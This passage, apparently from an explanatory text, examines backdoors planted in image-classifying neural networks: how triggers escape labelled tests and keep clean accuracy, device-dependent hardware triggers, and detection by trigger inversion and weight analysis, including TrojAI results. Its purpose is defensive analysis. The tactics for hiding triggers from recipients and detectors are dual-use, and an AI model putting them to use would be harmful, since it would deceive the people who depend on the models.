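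More computing power does not solve the problem for logic bombs, because the calculation assumes that future inputs will resemble the test inputs. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of use, and that a program's reliability in one setting does not establish its reliability in another. Representativeness is a demanding but reasonable condition for the accidental faults they discuss, because nobody deliberately arranges for the program to receive the inputs on which it fails.

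A test on labelled data can limit how often a logic bomb's trigger appeared in the past, but the planter can quickly change that frequency. Suppose a recipient tests 3 million road photographs, finds no triggered failure, and concludes that the trigger appears in less than one photograph in a million. This may be true until the planter puts a sticker on a stop sign, after which every clear photograph of that sign contains the trigger. A larger test would lower the limit on the past frequency without limiting how often the trigger appears later.

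The recipient can use the limit to work out how rarely a trigger should appear by accident. If a trigger appears in fewer than one image in a million, a recipient who classifies 10,000 images a day should encounter it by chance less than once every 100 days on average. This is useful for natural trojans, which no one is trying to set off.

Littlewood and Strigini also note that confidence after a test depends on what the tester believed beforehand. In one example, a tester wants to show that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand. He essentially has to believe in that chance before he starts. A recipient who accepts a network after a clean test similarly relies mostly on an earlier belief that the provider is honest.

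### Whether the planting shows in clean accuracy

Even if the trigger never appears in the test, planting it might have made the network slightly worse at its ordinary task. In the digit experiments of Gu and colleagues, error on images without the trigger rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, from 0.50 per cent. On 10,000 test images, that is about 67 errors instead of 50.

A count of about 50 errors typically varies by √50, or about 7, from one random set of test images to another. The difference between independent counts of about 50 and 67 typically varies by √(50 + 67), or about 11. A gap of 17 is 1.6 times that, so two equally good networks would differ by at least 17 errors about one time in nine.

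The comparison is more precise if both networks are tested on the same images, because any errors they share cancel out. If they shared 30 errors, one network would have 20 errors of its own and the other 37. The typical chance difference would then be √57, or about 7.5 errors, and the gap of 17 would be 2.3 times as large. For a single pair of networks, this would be some evidence of a real difference. But 0.17 points was the largest gap among 90 tampered networks, and if we treat the 90 gaps as independent, chance alone would produce one that large more often than not.

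A real difference would not prove tampering either, since two honest training runs can also produce networks of slightly different quality. The recipient usually has no honest network to compare with. He sees only the figure of 99.33 per cent, and if the contract requires 99 per cent, he has no reason to complain.

The planter can also influence the size of the gap. Gu and colleagues found that clean error rose with the proportion of triggered images in the training data, and that the attack already worked at 10 per cent. A careful planter would therefore use no more triggered images than the attack needs.

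### Fresh images from the place of use

The simplest way for a recipient to choose better test images is to collect and label them where the network will be used, instead of relying on a public collection that the planter may have studied. This catches triggers that are absent from the public images but occur naturally in the recipient's own.

The backdoor that Zombori and colleagues hid from a verifier is triggered by a slightly bright top left pixel, which the standard digit images never contain. A scanner that gave the paper a slightly grey background would set it off on almost every page, and every predicted digit would be one too high. A few dozen fresh scans would reveal this. Similarly, a speck of dust on the scanner's glass could set off a trigger made of one bright pixel in a corner.

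Fresh images test a network only under the conditions present when they were taken. Photographs taken in summer won't show snow, and none will show a sticker that the planter hasn't put up yet. The table above also applies only if the images are reasonably independent. At 30 frames a second, 10,000 consecutive video frames cover less than six minutes of driving and may show the same few signs hundreds of times.

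### Ordinary things as triggers

The trigger can also be something that belongs in the scene, such as the fork or the potted plant in the interpretability contest. Researchers call this a *semantic backdoor*. The attacker doesn't need to add a strange pattern to the picture, and a person who looks at the image later may notice nothing odd.

Such a trigger can appear in the recipient's test images, so the planter has to avoid anything too common. If he chose umbrellas, and one test image in 100 showed an umbrella, the network's measured accuracy could fall by up to one percentage point. A combination of ordinary things is much safer for him, because it rarely occurs by chance and anyone who knows it can still produce it deliberately. Suppose a door camera's network should report every visitor, and the planter wants it to ignore anyone with both an umbrella and a dog. If one visitor in 100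 has an umbrella and one in 50 has a dog, and the two are unrelated, only one in 5,000 has both. A test of 10,000 images would contain about two such visitors, and missing both would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points.

A recipient who suspects a particular condition can collect images of it on purpose, and then needs surprisingly few. The least reliable of the secret triggers in the interpretability contest worked 18 per cent of the time. With 16 images that contain such a trigger, the chance of at least one planted answer is

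1 − 0.82^16 ≈ 0.96

One wrong answer among 16 might be an ordinary mistake, so the recipient should collect more images and check whether the same unlikely answer recurs. With 50 images, the trigger would produce about nine planted answers, all the same class. In a network with 1,000 classes, ordinary errors would rarely give the same class that often.

The recipient still has to think of the condition that triggers the logic bomb. Covering 1,000 kinds of object with 16 images each takes 16,000 images, which a determined organisation could collect. But 1,000 objects form 499,500 pairs, which would take about 8 million images, many showing things that seldom appear together. Collecting images on purpose therefore works best when the recipient knows what an attacker would want. A border agency, for instance, might photograph volunteers in every kind of glasses, hat and scarf it can buy.

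### Comparison with a second network

Much of the labelling becomes unnecessary if the recipient has a second network for the same task. The recipient runs both networks on a large number of unlabelled images, and a person looks only at the images where the networks disagree. Software engineers call this *differential testing*. If each network is wrong on 3 per cent of images, they can disagree on at most 6 per cent, so in a test with 3 million images a person has to check at most 180,000.

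Differential testing assumes that the second network does not contain the same logic bomb. If that holds, the method can expose any trigger that appears in the images, including one nobody has thought of, but images without a trigger cannot reveal the logic bomb, however many networks are compared. The method makes it easier to test with a large n but does not change the formula for the chance of success.

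Separately built systems can also share faults. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of the same program each processed a million inputs and failed, on average, on 0.07 per cent of them. If the failures had been independent, two typical versions would have failed together on about one input in 2 million. They failed together much more often, and the experimenters rejected independence with 99 per cent confidence. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one version is more likely to defeat another.

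Two neural networks can share a fault because they learned from the same images. If somebody poisoned a public image collection, two honest providers who both trained on it could deliver networks with the same trigger. Both networks would give the same wrong answer when the trigger appeared, so comparing their outputs without labels would not reveal the fault.

Recent proposals differ in where the second network comes from. *Lie Detector* (2025) looks for inconsistencies between two networks that different providers trained independently on the same dataset. The recipient doesn't need a network already known to be clean. The method allows for both networks having backdoors, but if the providers colluded on one trigger, there would be fewer inconsistencies to find. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) proposes repeating the outsourced training.

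*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) assigns the detection to a consumer-protection authority. The authority supplies the training data and knows the architecture and the training method, so it can build a pool of networks and measure how similar the provider's network is to them. Unlike a single reference network, a pool can show how much honestly trained networks normally differ. The skin-cancer experiment of Zhang and colleagues lacked such a baseline.

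All these methods require paying for more training, which is the expense the recipient outsourced to avoid. A smaller network trained in-house would cost less, but it would make more errors and so leave more disagreements to check.

### Edits that should not change the answer

A recipient can also run an *invariance test*, which needs no labels and checks whether a network's answer stays the same after an edit that should not affect it. For example, a photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign if somebody brightens it slightly, crops its edge or adds a dot in a corner. If such an edit changes the network's answer, at least one of the two answers is wrong.

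The test can be exhaustive for some triggers. An image of a handwritten digit has 28 by 28 pixels, so a single bright pixel can be in 784 places. The recipient can brighten each pixel of an image in turn and run the network on all 784 versions. The one-pixel triggers of Gu and colleagues almost never failed, so this sweep would almost always find them. It is best to sweep images of two different digits, in case one already belongs to the class the planter chose.

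The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of pixels:

784 × 783 × 782 × 781 / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 16 billion

There are about 16 billion ways to choose four pixels to brighten in a 28 by 28 digit image. A computer that ran this small network 10,000 times a second would need about 18 days to test them all on one image, which is slow but possible. Five pixels would take nearly eight years. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, testing every choice of four at 1,000 runs a second would take more than eight million years, even with only one brightness and no colours.

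A tester often gets no sign that a picture is close to containing the trigger. The toy detector with nine weights responds to an x of five bright pixels and outputs zero if any of them is missing, so a picture with four of the five produces the same scores as a picture with none. Optimisation methods are meant to get around this by using the weights to choose the next change to the picture. A blind sweep depends on a good guess about the trigger's form, such as its size, shape or colour.

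Testing larger edits can cover triggers that are more likely. A recipient could paste each of 1,000 stickers onto 100 road signs and run the network on all 100,000 images in minutes. If one sticker were a yellow square, the tampered road-sign networks would obviously fail. But such edits also change the answers of untampered networks, as the yellow square did, so the tester should look for a sticker that sends most signs to the same wrong class rather than treat every changed answer as suspicious.

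If a test photograph already contains an unknown trigger, testers can look for it by covering one part of the picture at a time. The network should return to the correct answer when the trigger is covered. This works for a small sticker, but it would not isolate a colour cast spread over the whole image.

### Which parts of the network the test has used

Software testers often measure how much of a program their tests have run, since a line that has never run could do anything. For a neural network, the equivalent is *neuron coverage*, the share of units that at least one test image has activated. In the toy classifier, the planted filter outputs zero on every clean image, so a tester who recorded each unit's activity would find one that had never activated.

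There is some indirect evidence that measuring coverage could help with real networks. Gu and colleagues did not test coverage as a method, but the sticker-detecting neurons in their road-sign networks would have stood out as unused on clean images alone. A network without a logic bomb can also contain neurons that no test image activates, so an unused neuron is a reason to look further but not proof of a logic bomb.

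The tester then needs an image that activates the unused unit. Random black-and-white images would work for the toy filter. At each of its 676 positions, the filter has a one in 512 chance of matching the x, so roughly 70 per cent of these images would activate it somewhere and add at least 50 to the score for "speed limit". Random images would not work for a detector that required an exact pattern of ten by ten pixels, since the chance of a match at any position would be one in 2^100.

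Even full coverage can miss a logic bomb. Suppose the toy network has two planted detectors, one for a cross and one for a ring, and each adds 6 to the score for "speed limit". A stop sign normally scores 12 for "stop sign" and 3 for "speed limit". With either mark alone, the speed-limit score rises to 9 and the answer stays correct. With both, it rises to 15 and the answer changes. A tester who tries each mark separately therefore activates both detectors without seeing the planted answer.

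Testers could also try to cover combinations of units, but they would face the same combinatorial explosion as a naive verifier. Thomas Read's formulas also showed that a hidden exception doesn't always leave an unused step to find.

### Conditions outside the image

A convolutional network has no access to the date, the user's name or the state of a company's accounts unless these appear in its input, so Davis Lu's condition would not work in one. The network's output depends only on the image, the weights and the computer's arithmetic. The attacks on verifiers showed that the arithmetic can itself act as a trigger.

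In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) added up the squares of 10,000 numbers on two different graphics processors, the type of chip that runs most neural networks. Each number was 0.01, so the exact answer was 1. An Nvidia A100 gave about 0.99999994 and an Nvidia H100 gave 0.99999905, because the two chips grouped the additions differently. Differences this small rarely change which class gets the highest score.

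Rounding differences between devices can change the predicted class when two classes are almost tied. An attacker can exploit this by choosing one image and altering the weights slightly, so that the image lies almost exactly on the boundary between two classes. The attacker then adjusts the network until rounding puts the image on one side of the boundary on one device and on the other side on another device. The device acts as the trigger, and the image itself contains nothing unusual.

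Möller and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18 and EfficientNetV2-S, which are mainly convolutional, and on a vision transformer, all trained on ImageNet. The five Nvidia devices were an H100, an A100, an A100 in a mode that divides it into virtual parts, an A40 and a Quadro RTX 6000. For each pair of devices, the researchers made 100 attempts, each with a different randomly chosen image. An attempt succeeded if the two devices classified the image differently.

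The paper reports success rates above 94 per cent for every pair but one. The exception was ResNet-18 on the ordinary and the divided A100, which gave bit-for-bit identical results, so there was no difference to exploit. The 94 per cent minimum seems slightly too high, because the transformer averaged 94 per cent over several pairs, with a spread of 6 points, and some of those pairs must have been lower. The altered networks kept a median of 99.8 per cent of their original performance.

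In a harder version of the attack, the network had to misclassify the image on one device and classify it correctly on all the others. This worked at least 90 per cent of the time for both convolutional networks, and between 64 and 93 per cent of the time for the transformer. The attack succeeded more than 50 per cent of the time with up to four chosen images in the same network, but was ineffective with larger sets.

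A labelled test is very unlikely to include the chosen image, and even if it does, the network will still give the right answer on a device that doesn't trigger the attack. Möller and colleagues describe a victim who develops on small machines and uses more powerful ones in production. An investigator who ran the suspicious image on a development machine would find nothing wrong. Measuring neuron coverage would not help either, because the attack doesn't require any unit to stay inactive. In the two convolutional networks, the difference between devices built up gradually over many layers.

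The researchers tried four defences, with mixed results:

| Defence | What remained of the attack |
|---|---|
| Adding a little noise to every image | Still effective with very slight noise, but success fell quickly as the noise increased |
| Changing how many images the device processes together | Anywhere from nearly 100% to nearly 0%, depending on the network and devices |
| Running parts of the network at lower precision | About 25% for the transformer, 20% for EfficientNet and 10% for ResNet |
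| One further training step on clean images | 5.98% for the transformer, 0.34% for ResNet and 0.00% for EfficientNet |

The last defence used a batch of only 256 images. Evidently, almost any real change to the weights breaks an exact tie, so Möller and colleagues recommend modifying the network before using it. This fragility is encouraging for hardware triggers but has little bearing on an ordinary trigger such as a sticker, which can survive much more training.

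Other researchers have planted backdoors that appear only when a recipient compresses a network by storing its weights with fewer digits, or when a compiler translates it for a particular machine. Both steps slightly change the function the network computes, so a recipient should test the final version on the device that will run it, not just the file the provider sent.

### When labelled data does expose a logic bomb

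Tests with labelled data are most likely to expose a logic bomb when whoever planted it was careless. The three networks that Gu and colleagues trained on road signs kept an average accuracy close to the original, but all did worse on clean speed-limit signs, the class that the stickers caused them to output. They classified 82.9, 76.3 and 84.7 per cent of these correctly, against 88.3 per cent for the untampered network. Better results on warning signs partly offset this loss in the average. With 200 clean speed-limit signs, a recipient would expect about 177 correct answers from the untampered network and 153 from the worst of the tampered ones. That gap is more than three times the usual chance variation, so a recipient who checked each class separately and knew roughly what accuracy to expect would have seen that something was wrong.

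It also helps to look at the errors instead of only counting them. In the earlier example of a test with 10,000 road signs, 20 images contained the trigger by chance, too few to noticeably affect the accuracy. But among the errors, at most a few hundred images, those 20 would all have the same sticker and get the same wrong answer. Sorting errors by the correct class and the predicted class makes such a group easier to find.

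The strongest evidence usually comes after an incident, when the recipient has an image on which the network failed and can guess why. Suppose a car has driven past a stop sign with a yellow note on it. An investigator can photograph ten other stop signs with and without a similar note. The tampered network would classify about nine of the ten signs with notes as speed limits, while the untampered one would get about two wrong. Ten labelled pairs could confirm a trigger that tests on millions of ordinary photographs had missed, but they could not prove that somebody had planted it.

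If the device was the trigger, new photographs would not help the investigator, because the tampering affects only the chosen image. The investigator would need the original image file and the same type of processor, and would have to run the network at the same numerical precision and with the same number of images at a time.

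## What do searches for triggers and scans of weights find?

A recipient who has a network's weights can check for a logic bomb without waiting for its trigger to turn up in a test image. Trigger inversion uses the weights to search for a trigger, while weight analysis judges the network by the statistics of its weights alone. Research teams in the TrojAI programme tried both methods on thousands of networks. The best detectors usually gave trojaned networks higher scores than clean ones, but they did worse on unfamiliar kinds of network, and they found some triggers that nobody had planted.

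### Working backwards to a trigger

Most searches derive from Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019. It exploits a side effect of planting a trigger. To make an untampered network classify other digits as a 7, you normally have to change many pixels, but if somebody has planted a trigger for class 7, adding the trigger is enough. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes this as a "shortcut" from the true label to the planted one. For each class, Neural Cleanse measures how small a change can make the network assign other inputs to that class.

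A candidate trigger consists of a mask m and a pattern Δ. For each pixel, the mask has a number between 0 (keep the original) and 1 (replace it), and the pattern has the replacement value. Applied to a clean image x, they give

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

where the multiplication is pixel by pixel. For a class t, the program looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

Σ E(f(x′), t) + λ|m|

The sum runs over a small set of clean images. E is the network's error if t were the right answer, |m| is the sum of the numbers in the mask, and λ determines how much a small mask matters. The program reduces this total in small steps, much as in training, but adjusts the mask and pattern instead of the weights.

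The whole procedure has three steps:

1. Find the smallest mask and pattern that send nearly all the clean images to one class.
2. Repeat this for every class.
3. Check whether one class needs a much smaller mask than the others.

In the third step, Neural Cleanse calculates the median mask size and how far each size is from it. The median of these distances is the median absolute deviation (MAD). The anomaly index of a class is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by 1.4826 × MAD, which is about one standard deviation for numbers that follow a bell curve. A class is suspicious if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

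Suppose that the search gives these mask sizes for a network that reads digits:

| Class | Mask size | Distance from the median (65) | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 57 | 8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 71 | 6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 62 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 78 | 13 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 60 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 74 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 9 | 56 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 64 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 69 | 4 | 0.5 |

The MAD is 5.5, so each distance is divided by 1.4826 × 5.5 ≈ 8.15. Class 7 stands out, and its mask and pattern show roughly what the trigger looks like. With the average and standard deviation instead, class 7 would score only 2.8, because its own extreme value would lower the average and raise the standard deviation.

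A clean network can have an index above 2. If its mask sizes follow a bell curve, about 2.3 per cent of classes will be more than two standard deviations below the mean. If the classes are also independent, a clean network with ten classes has about a 21 per cent chance of containing at least one such class, and a network with 43 classes has about a 63 per cent chance. *Towards A Critical Evaluation* misreads the statistic when it states that a network with an index above 2 is more than 95 per cent likely to contain a backdoor. Researchers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023), for example, uses 7.

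### Triggers the search misses

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, looks the same every time and works on many images. A sticker on a road sign fits this description, but many other triggers do not.

*Backdoor Mitigation* tested a trigger called WaNet, which slightly warps the whole picture instead of adding anything to it. The recovered triggers were small for both tampered and untampered pairs of classes, so even the threshold of 7 did not separate them. Later methods search for a trigger in the network's internal features instead of the picture's pixels. Reese and colleagues report that one of these, FeatureRE, identified trojaned networks with 93 per cent accuracy in tests that included WaNet.

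A trigger may also work only on images of one class, such as stop signs. A search for a trigger that moves images of every other class into the planted class can miss it, so each pair of original and planted class has to be searched separately. Ten classes form 90 pairs, and 120 classes, the most in one TrojAI round, form 14,280.

K-Arm, a program by a team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, reduced this work. It switches between classes every few steps rather than finishing one before starting the next, and it mostly picks candidates whose triggers are small or shrinking fast. It sometimes picks at random, so that the others get another try. This cut scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent compared with two well-known earlier programs, one of them Neural Cleanse. In one TrojAI network, the trigger for the planted class was still larger than many others until the fifth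 round of the search, so a program that gave up on large triggers early would have missed it.

Scanning is harder for networks that locate several objects in one picture, because the trigger may affect any of them. Reese and colleagues report that existing programs took an average of 50 hours to scan one such network, against a time limit of ten minutes. The Purdue team's ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising objects.

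The search can also fail on the triggers it was designed for. It changes the mask and pattern a little at a time, so it can reach a point where every small change makes the result worse, even though a much better trigger exists. *Pick your Poison* (2023) notes that Neural Cleanse sometimes gets stuck this way and misses ordinary patches.

Neural Cleanse's search misses a logic bomb tied to a single image. In the skin-cancer experiment, the altered system classified one patient's melanoma as benign. No small piece of that photograph has the same effect when pasted onto other photographs, so there is no small mask to find. The search could reach the trigger only by extending the mask over the whole image, which would replace every picture with that patient's. But a mask of that size works for any class of any network, since the pattern can be an ordinary picture of the class. Neural Cleanse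 flags only unusually small masks, so it would not flag this one.

### Judging a network by its weights

Weight analysis doesn't run any images through the network, so it can work however few images the trigger affects, as long as planting the trigger left a trace in the weights. The simplest methods look for an anomaly within one network. A team at the University of California, San Diego, studied triggers that send images of every class to one planted class. Because those images vary so much, the last layer has to give the planted class a high score for a wide range of features. The weights leading to that class therefore tend to have a larger sum than those leading to any other class.

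The team looks for such a class with Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its neighbour by the range of all the values. Suppose that the weights leading to ten classes add up to 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.2, 2.3, 2.4 and 3.9. Then

Q = (3.9 − 2.4) / (3.9 − 1.8) ≈ 0.71

In standard tables, a value above about 0.47 marks an outlier among ten numbers, at 95 per cent confidence. But these sums also vary in clean networks, by an amount that depends on the architecture and the training images. The team therefore recommends using a large collection of clean and trojaned networks to set the threshold.

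Most weight analysis relies on such reference networks. Researchers train many clean and trojaned networks and calculate statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. They then train an ordinary classifier on these statistics to tell the two groups apart. Checking a new network is then usually quick, but the result is only a probability that the network is trojaned, and the recipient gets no trigger to test.

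The reference networks have to resemble the suspect one, because the classifier learns whatever separates the two groups it was trained on. One method in TrojAI classifies networks by their individual weights. It might learn, for example, that weight number 40,000 tends to be higher in trojaned networks. This is useful only if that weight has the same role in every network. It often does if the networks began as copies of one trained network and were then trained further, but not if each began with its own random weights, because the units of a layer can end up in a different order.

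Reese and colleagues measured the method by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen trojaned network a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. On small digit classifiers trained from random starting weights, the method's AUC was only 0.54. Sorting the weights of each layer by size before comparing them, so that the order of the units no longer mattered, raised the AUC to 0.87. For a group of TrojAI networks that shared a common starting point, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 because it discarded useful information about where each weight belonged.

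One team's weight analysis also became less accurate as the networks grew, even with the same training images and type of trigger. A small network has little room for an extra task, so planting a trigger requires large changes to individual weights, while in a large network many tiny changes can together have the same effect. Reese and colleagues warn that other factors may contribute. Larger networks give the classifier more statistics to consider, so it needs more reference networks to learn which matter, and the networks also differed in architecture.

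### How TrojAI tested the detectors

Researchers who choose their own test networks may unintentionally choose ones that suit their detector. TrojAI avoided this by having NIST and its partners build the networks while other teams wrote the detectors. For each round, NIST released a set of training networks and kept two more sets secret, one for regular testing and one in reserve. Teams submitted their detectors as self-contained programs, and NIST ran them on the secret networks on machines without an internet connection. The programme produced 19,264 networks, about half of them trojaned, for tasks ranging from recognising images to detecting malicious software.

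The image classifiers in the early rounds recognised artificial traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. Most triggers were coloured polygons on the sign or in the background, and others were filters that changed the colours of the whole picture. Some triggers worked only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour, and a network could contain up to four triggers. The builders also trained the networks on correctly labelled images with triggers in the wrong place or on the wrong class, so that the networks would learn the exact condition.

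| Round | Training networks | Test networks | Reserve networks | Best AUC reported for trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.91 |
| August 2020 | 1,104 | 144 | 144 | 0.91 |
| December 2020 | 1,008 | 288 | 288 | 0.92 |
| February 2021 | 1,007 | 288 | 288 | 0.93 |
| September 2022 | 288 | 216 | 216 | 0.86 |

The Purdue team had the best of these results in the first three rounds, and SRI International, a research institute, had the best in the other two. The scores stayed similar through the first four rounds, even though NIST intended each round to be harder than the last.

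At first, NIST scored detectors by cross-entropy, which is −ln(q) for each network, where q is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower scores are better. A detector that always answers "50 per cent" scores 0.69, and teams had to get below half of that. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A detector scores 0.9 for calling a clean network 60 per cent likely to be trojaned, but 4.6 for calling it 99 per cent likely. In August 2020, a detector from Indiana University had an AUC of 0.71, clearly better than chance, but a cross-entropy of 6.19, far worse than always answering "50 per cent". Teams began to avoid extreme answers to protect their scores, and the programme later made the AUC its main measure.

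### Which methods won

Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as networks grew. But in rounds where the reference networks closely matched the test networks, weight analysis did at least as well:

| Round | Trigger inversion, AUC | Weight analysis that compares individual weights, AUC (best of seven settings) |
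|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.56 |

The August 2022 networks used only two architectures and one set of images, so a classifier could learn exactly what a trojan looked like in them. The February 2023 networks used more architectures and several sets of images, and the classifier had only 121 networks to learn from. On these, weight analysis did little better than guessing, though a different version that used general statistics of each layer scored 0.75. Trigger inversion's performance fell much less, because it tests what a network does with images instead of comparing its weights with those of other networks.

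A recipient with a single downloaded network is usually closer to the situation of February 2023. To use weight analysis well, they would have to train a set of clean and trojaned networks with the same architecture, similar images and, ideally, the same starting weights. Few recipients who outsource their training could afford this. A large organisation that checks many similar networks could spread the cost across them.

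### Detectors that learned the round

The detectors were themselves trained on examples, so they could learn the examples instead of the task, as any trained system can. Reese and colleagues checked for this by running detectors from each of three rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the networks from the other two.

The Purdue team's August detectors did well on the August networks, but only a little of that performance carried over to the December networks, and they did poorly on the February ones. None of the team's December detectors worked well on the February networks either. Its February detectors were more general, since some also did well on the August networks and reasonably well on the December ones. SRI's February detectors did well only on the February networks. All three rounds used the same kind of artificial traffic signs, so their networks differed much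 less from one another than a TrojAI network differs from one that somebody downloads to sort medical images.

Some detectors had also overfitted to their training networks. Three of the Purdue team's early submissions in February were very accurate on the public networks but poor on the secret ones. The team's next submission did worse on the public networks and better on the secret ones, as expected if the team had corrected the problem. Teams could submit roughly every twelve hours, so they might also have tuned their detectors to the test networks by trial and error. Reese and colleagues checked three groups of submissions and found no sign of this, since scores on the test networks were not much better than those on the reserve.

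A later attempt to run older detectors on the networks of September 2022 failed because a software update had left the detectors unable to load these newer networks. Even a detector that scores well therefore needs maintenance to keep working on new networks.

### What makes a trojan harder to detect

NIST knew how it had made each network, so it could compare the networks that detectors classified correctly with those they misclassified. In September 2022, detectors correctly classified 76 per cent of networks with fewer than 15 classes and 87 per cent of the others. Colour filters were also easier to detect than local polygons. This is surprising, because a filter changes every pixel and so violates the assumption that triggers are small. A change to the whole picture may leave more evidence elsewhere in the network.

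It is less clear how well searches find triggers that work only some of the time. These are probably harder to find, since trigger inversion looks for a pattern that changes how the network classifies nearly every image. In its experiments, *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) treats a network as clean if no recovered trigger works on more than 90 per cent of images. The triggers in the interpretability contest described earlier worked on 18 to 40 per cent of images, so this rule would treat a network containing them as clean unless the search happened to find a stronger version.

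The image rounds of TrojAI give conflicting evidence about which trojans are harder to detect. In February 2021, detectors did worse on networks with lower accuracy on triggered images, which probably means the planted answer appeared less often, but in September 2022 they did worse on networks with higher accuracy. Reese and colleagues also contradict themselves about the share of training images that contained the trigger in the February round. They write in their discussion that a larger share made trojans harder to detect, but in their conclusion that a smaller share did.

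These results come from about 300 networks, a very small sample of the roughly 900 million that NIST could have produced by varying its settings in February 2021. NIST also did not control how accurate each network turned out to be, so accuracy may be a proxy for another factor. The programme's separate experiments on triggers with low success rates used language models, so the question remains open for image classifiers.

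### Triggers that nobody planted

False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI. Many came from natural trojans, such as a learned link between grass and cows. Trigger inversion looks for any small change that pushes many images into one class, regardless of how the network acquired the weakness.

*Pick your Poison* used Neural Cleanse to search a classifier of small photographs for a trigger for the class "airplane", which nobody had poisoned. The search produced a pattern that looks like an airplane. Pasting an airplane into a picture tends to make any network classify it as one. The pattern worked almost every time, so its success rate was as good as a planted trigger's.

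The builders of the TrojAI networks tried to make planted triggers easier to distinguish from accidental ones. They trained the networks to resist adversarial examples, which makes accidental triggers weaker, and they required high accuracy so that detectors would not mistake ordinary errors for trojans. These precautions helped, but teams still had to write filters to remove false alarms. Few people who download a network can count on its builders having taken the same precautions.

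One such filter, Ex-Ray, tests whether a trigger merely exploits the normal difference between two classes. Suppose a network tells two people, Alex and Brian, apart by their noses. Replacing the internal features for Alex's nose with those for Brian's makes the network classify Alex as Brian, and the reverse exchange makes it classify Brian as Alex. Ex-Ray uses clean images to find the smallest group of neurons for which both exchanges work, then finds the neurons through which the suspected trigger acts. If the two groups largely overlap, the trigger is probably natural, like a picture of Brian's nose. If a yellow square makes the network classify Alex as Brian through quite different neurons, somebody probably planted it. Ex-Ray raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25 per cent, and that of another detector, ABS, by 17 to 41 per cent.

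How often a trigger works does not always show whether it was planted. Reese and colleagues note that in networks that locate objects, patches nobody planted can work more than 50 per cent of the time. When a planted backdoor responded only to a very specific pattern, the search often recovered versions of the trigger that worked just 50 to 70 per cent of the time. ODSCAN therefore also considers how confident the network is about each object.

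An alarm from trigger inversion shows that a small change can push many images into one class. It is weak evidence that anybody planned the vulnerability, and a recipient who accused the provider on that basis alone would often be wrong. But outsiders can exploit natural trojans too, so detectors can also help to find and repair flaws in honestly trained networks, as Reese and colleagues point out.

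### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer tests of image classifiers show that backdoors remain difficult to detect when researchers do not know the attack in advance. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025) describes a contest in which teams had to identify backdoored networks in a private collection, with one minute of computing time for each. The networks had been trained on common datasets, such as handwritten digits and small photographs, and contained several types of backdoor. The winning team judged 79 per cent of them correctly, the second team 78 per cent and the tenth 65 per cent. A recipient who spent a day on one network could probably do better.

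The mix of networks in a benchmark can make a detector look better than it is. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) introduces a collection of 5,124 backdoored networks and 382 clean ones, trained on digits, road signs and two sets of everyday photographs. Because so few are clean, a detector that flagged every network would be right 93 per cent of the time, so the false-alarm rate needs to be reported separately. Most of the backdoored networks (4,320) also have triggers that send images of every class to one planted class, which is the case that suits Neural Cleanse best.

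*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors* points out that one published detector, BTI-DBF, names the most suspicious class in any network, so it reports a backdoor every time. The detector measures how often the network predicts each class, and the paper adds a threshold of one divided by the number of classes. This threshold is very low, since the most frequent of ten classes always accounts for at least a tenth of the predictions.

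An attacker who knows which detector a recipient uses can also design a trojan to evade it, so *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* includes 240 networks with trojans designed against its own detector.

### How to read an alarm or a pass

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if trojans are rare. Suppose that one network in 1,000 is trojaned, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of trojaned networks but also raises an alarm for 10 per cent of clean ones. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows how many of the networks in circulation are trojaned. Among 100,000 networks, the detector would then give these results:

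| | Alarm | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 9,990 | 89,910 | 99,900 |
| Total | 10,080 | 89,920 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,080 alarms are correct, so an alarm means a 0.9 per cent chance that the network is trojaned. Of the networks that pass, 10 in 89,920 are trojaned, or about 0.01 per cent. In general, if p is the share of trojaned networks, s the share of them that the detector catches and r the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is correct is

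s × p / (s × p + r × (1 − p))

In TrojAI, p was about one half, so 90 per cent of the same detector's alarms would have been right. An alarm multiplies the odds of a trojan by 0.9/0.1 = 9 in both cases, but the odds start at 1 to 1 in TrojAI and at 1 to 999 in the example.

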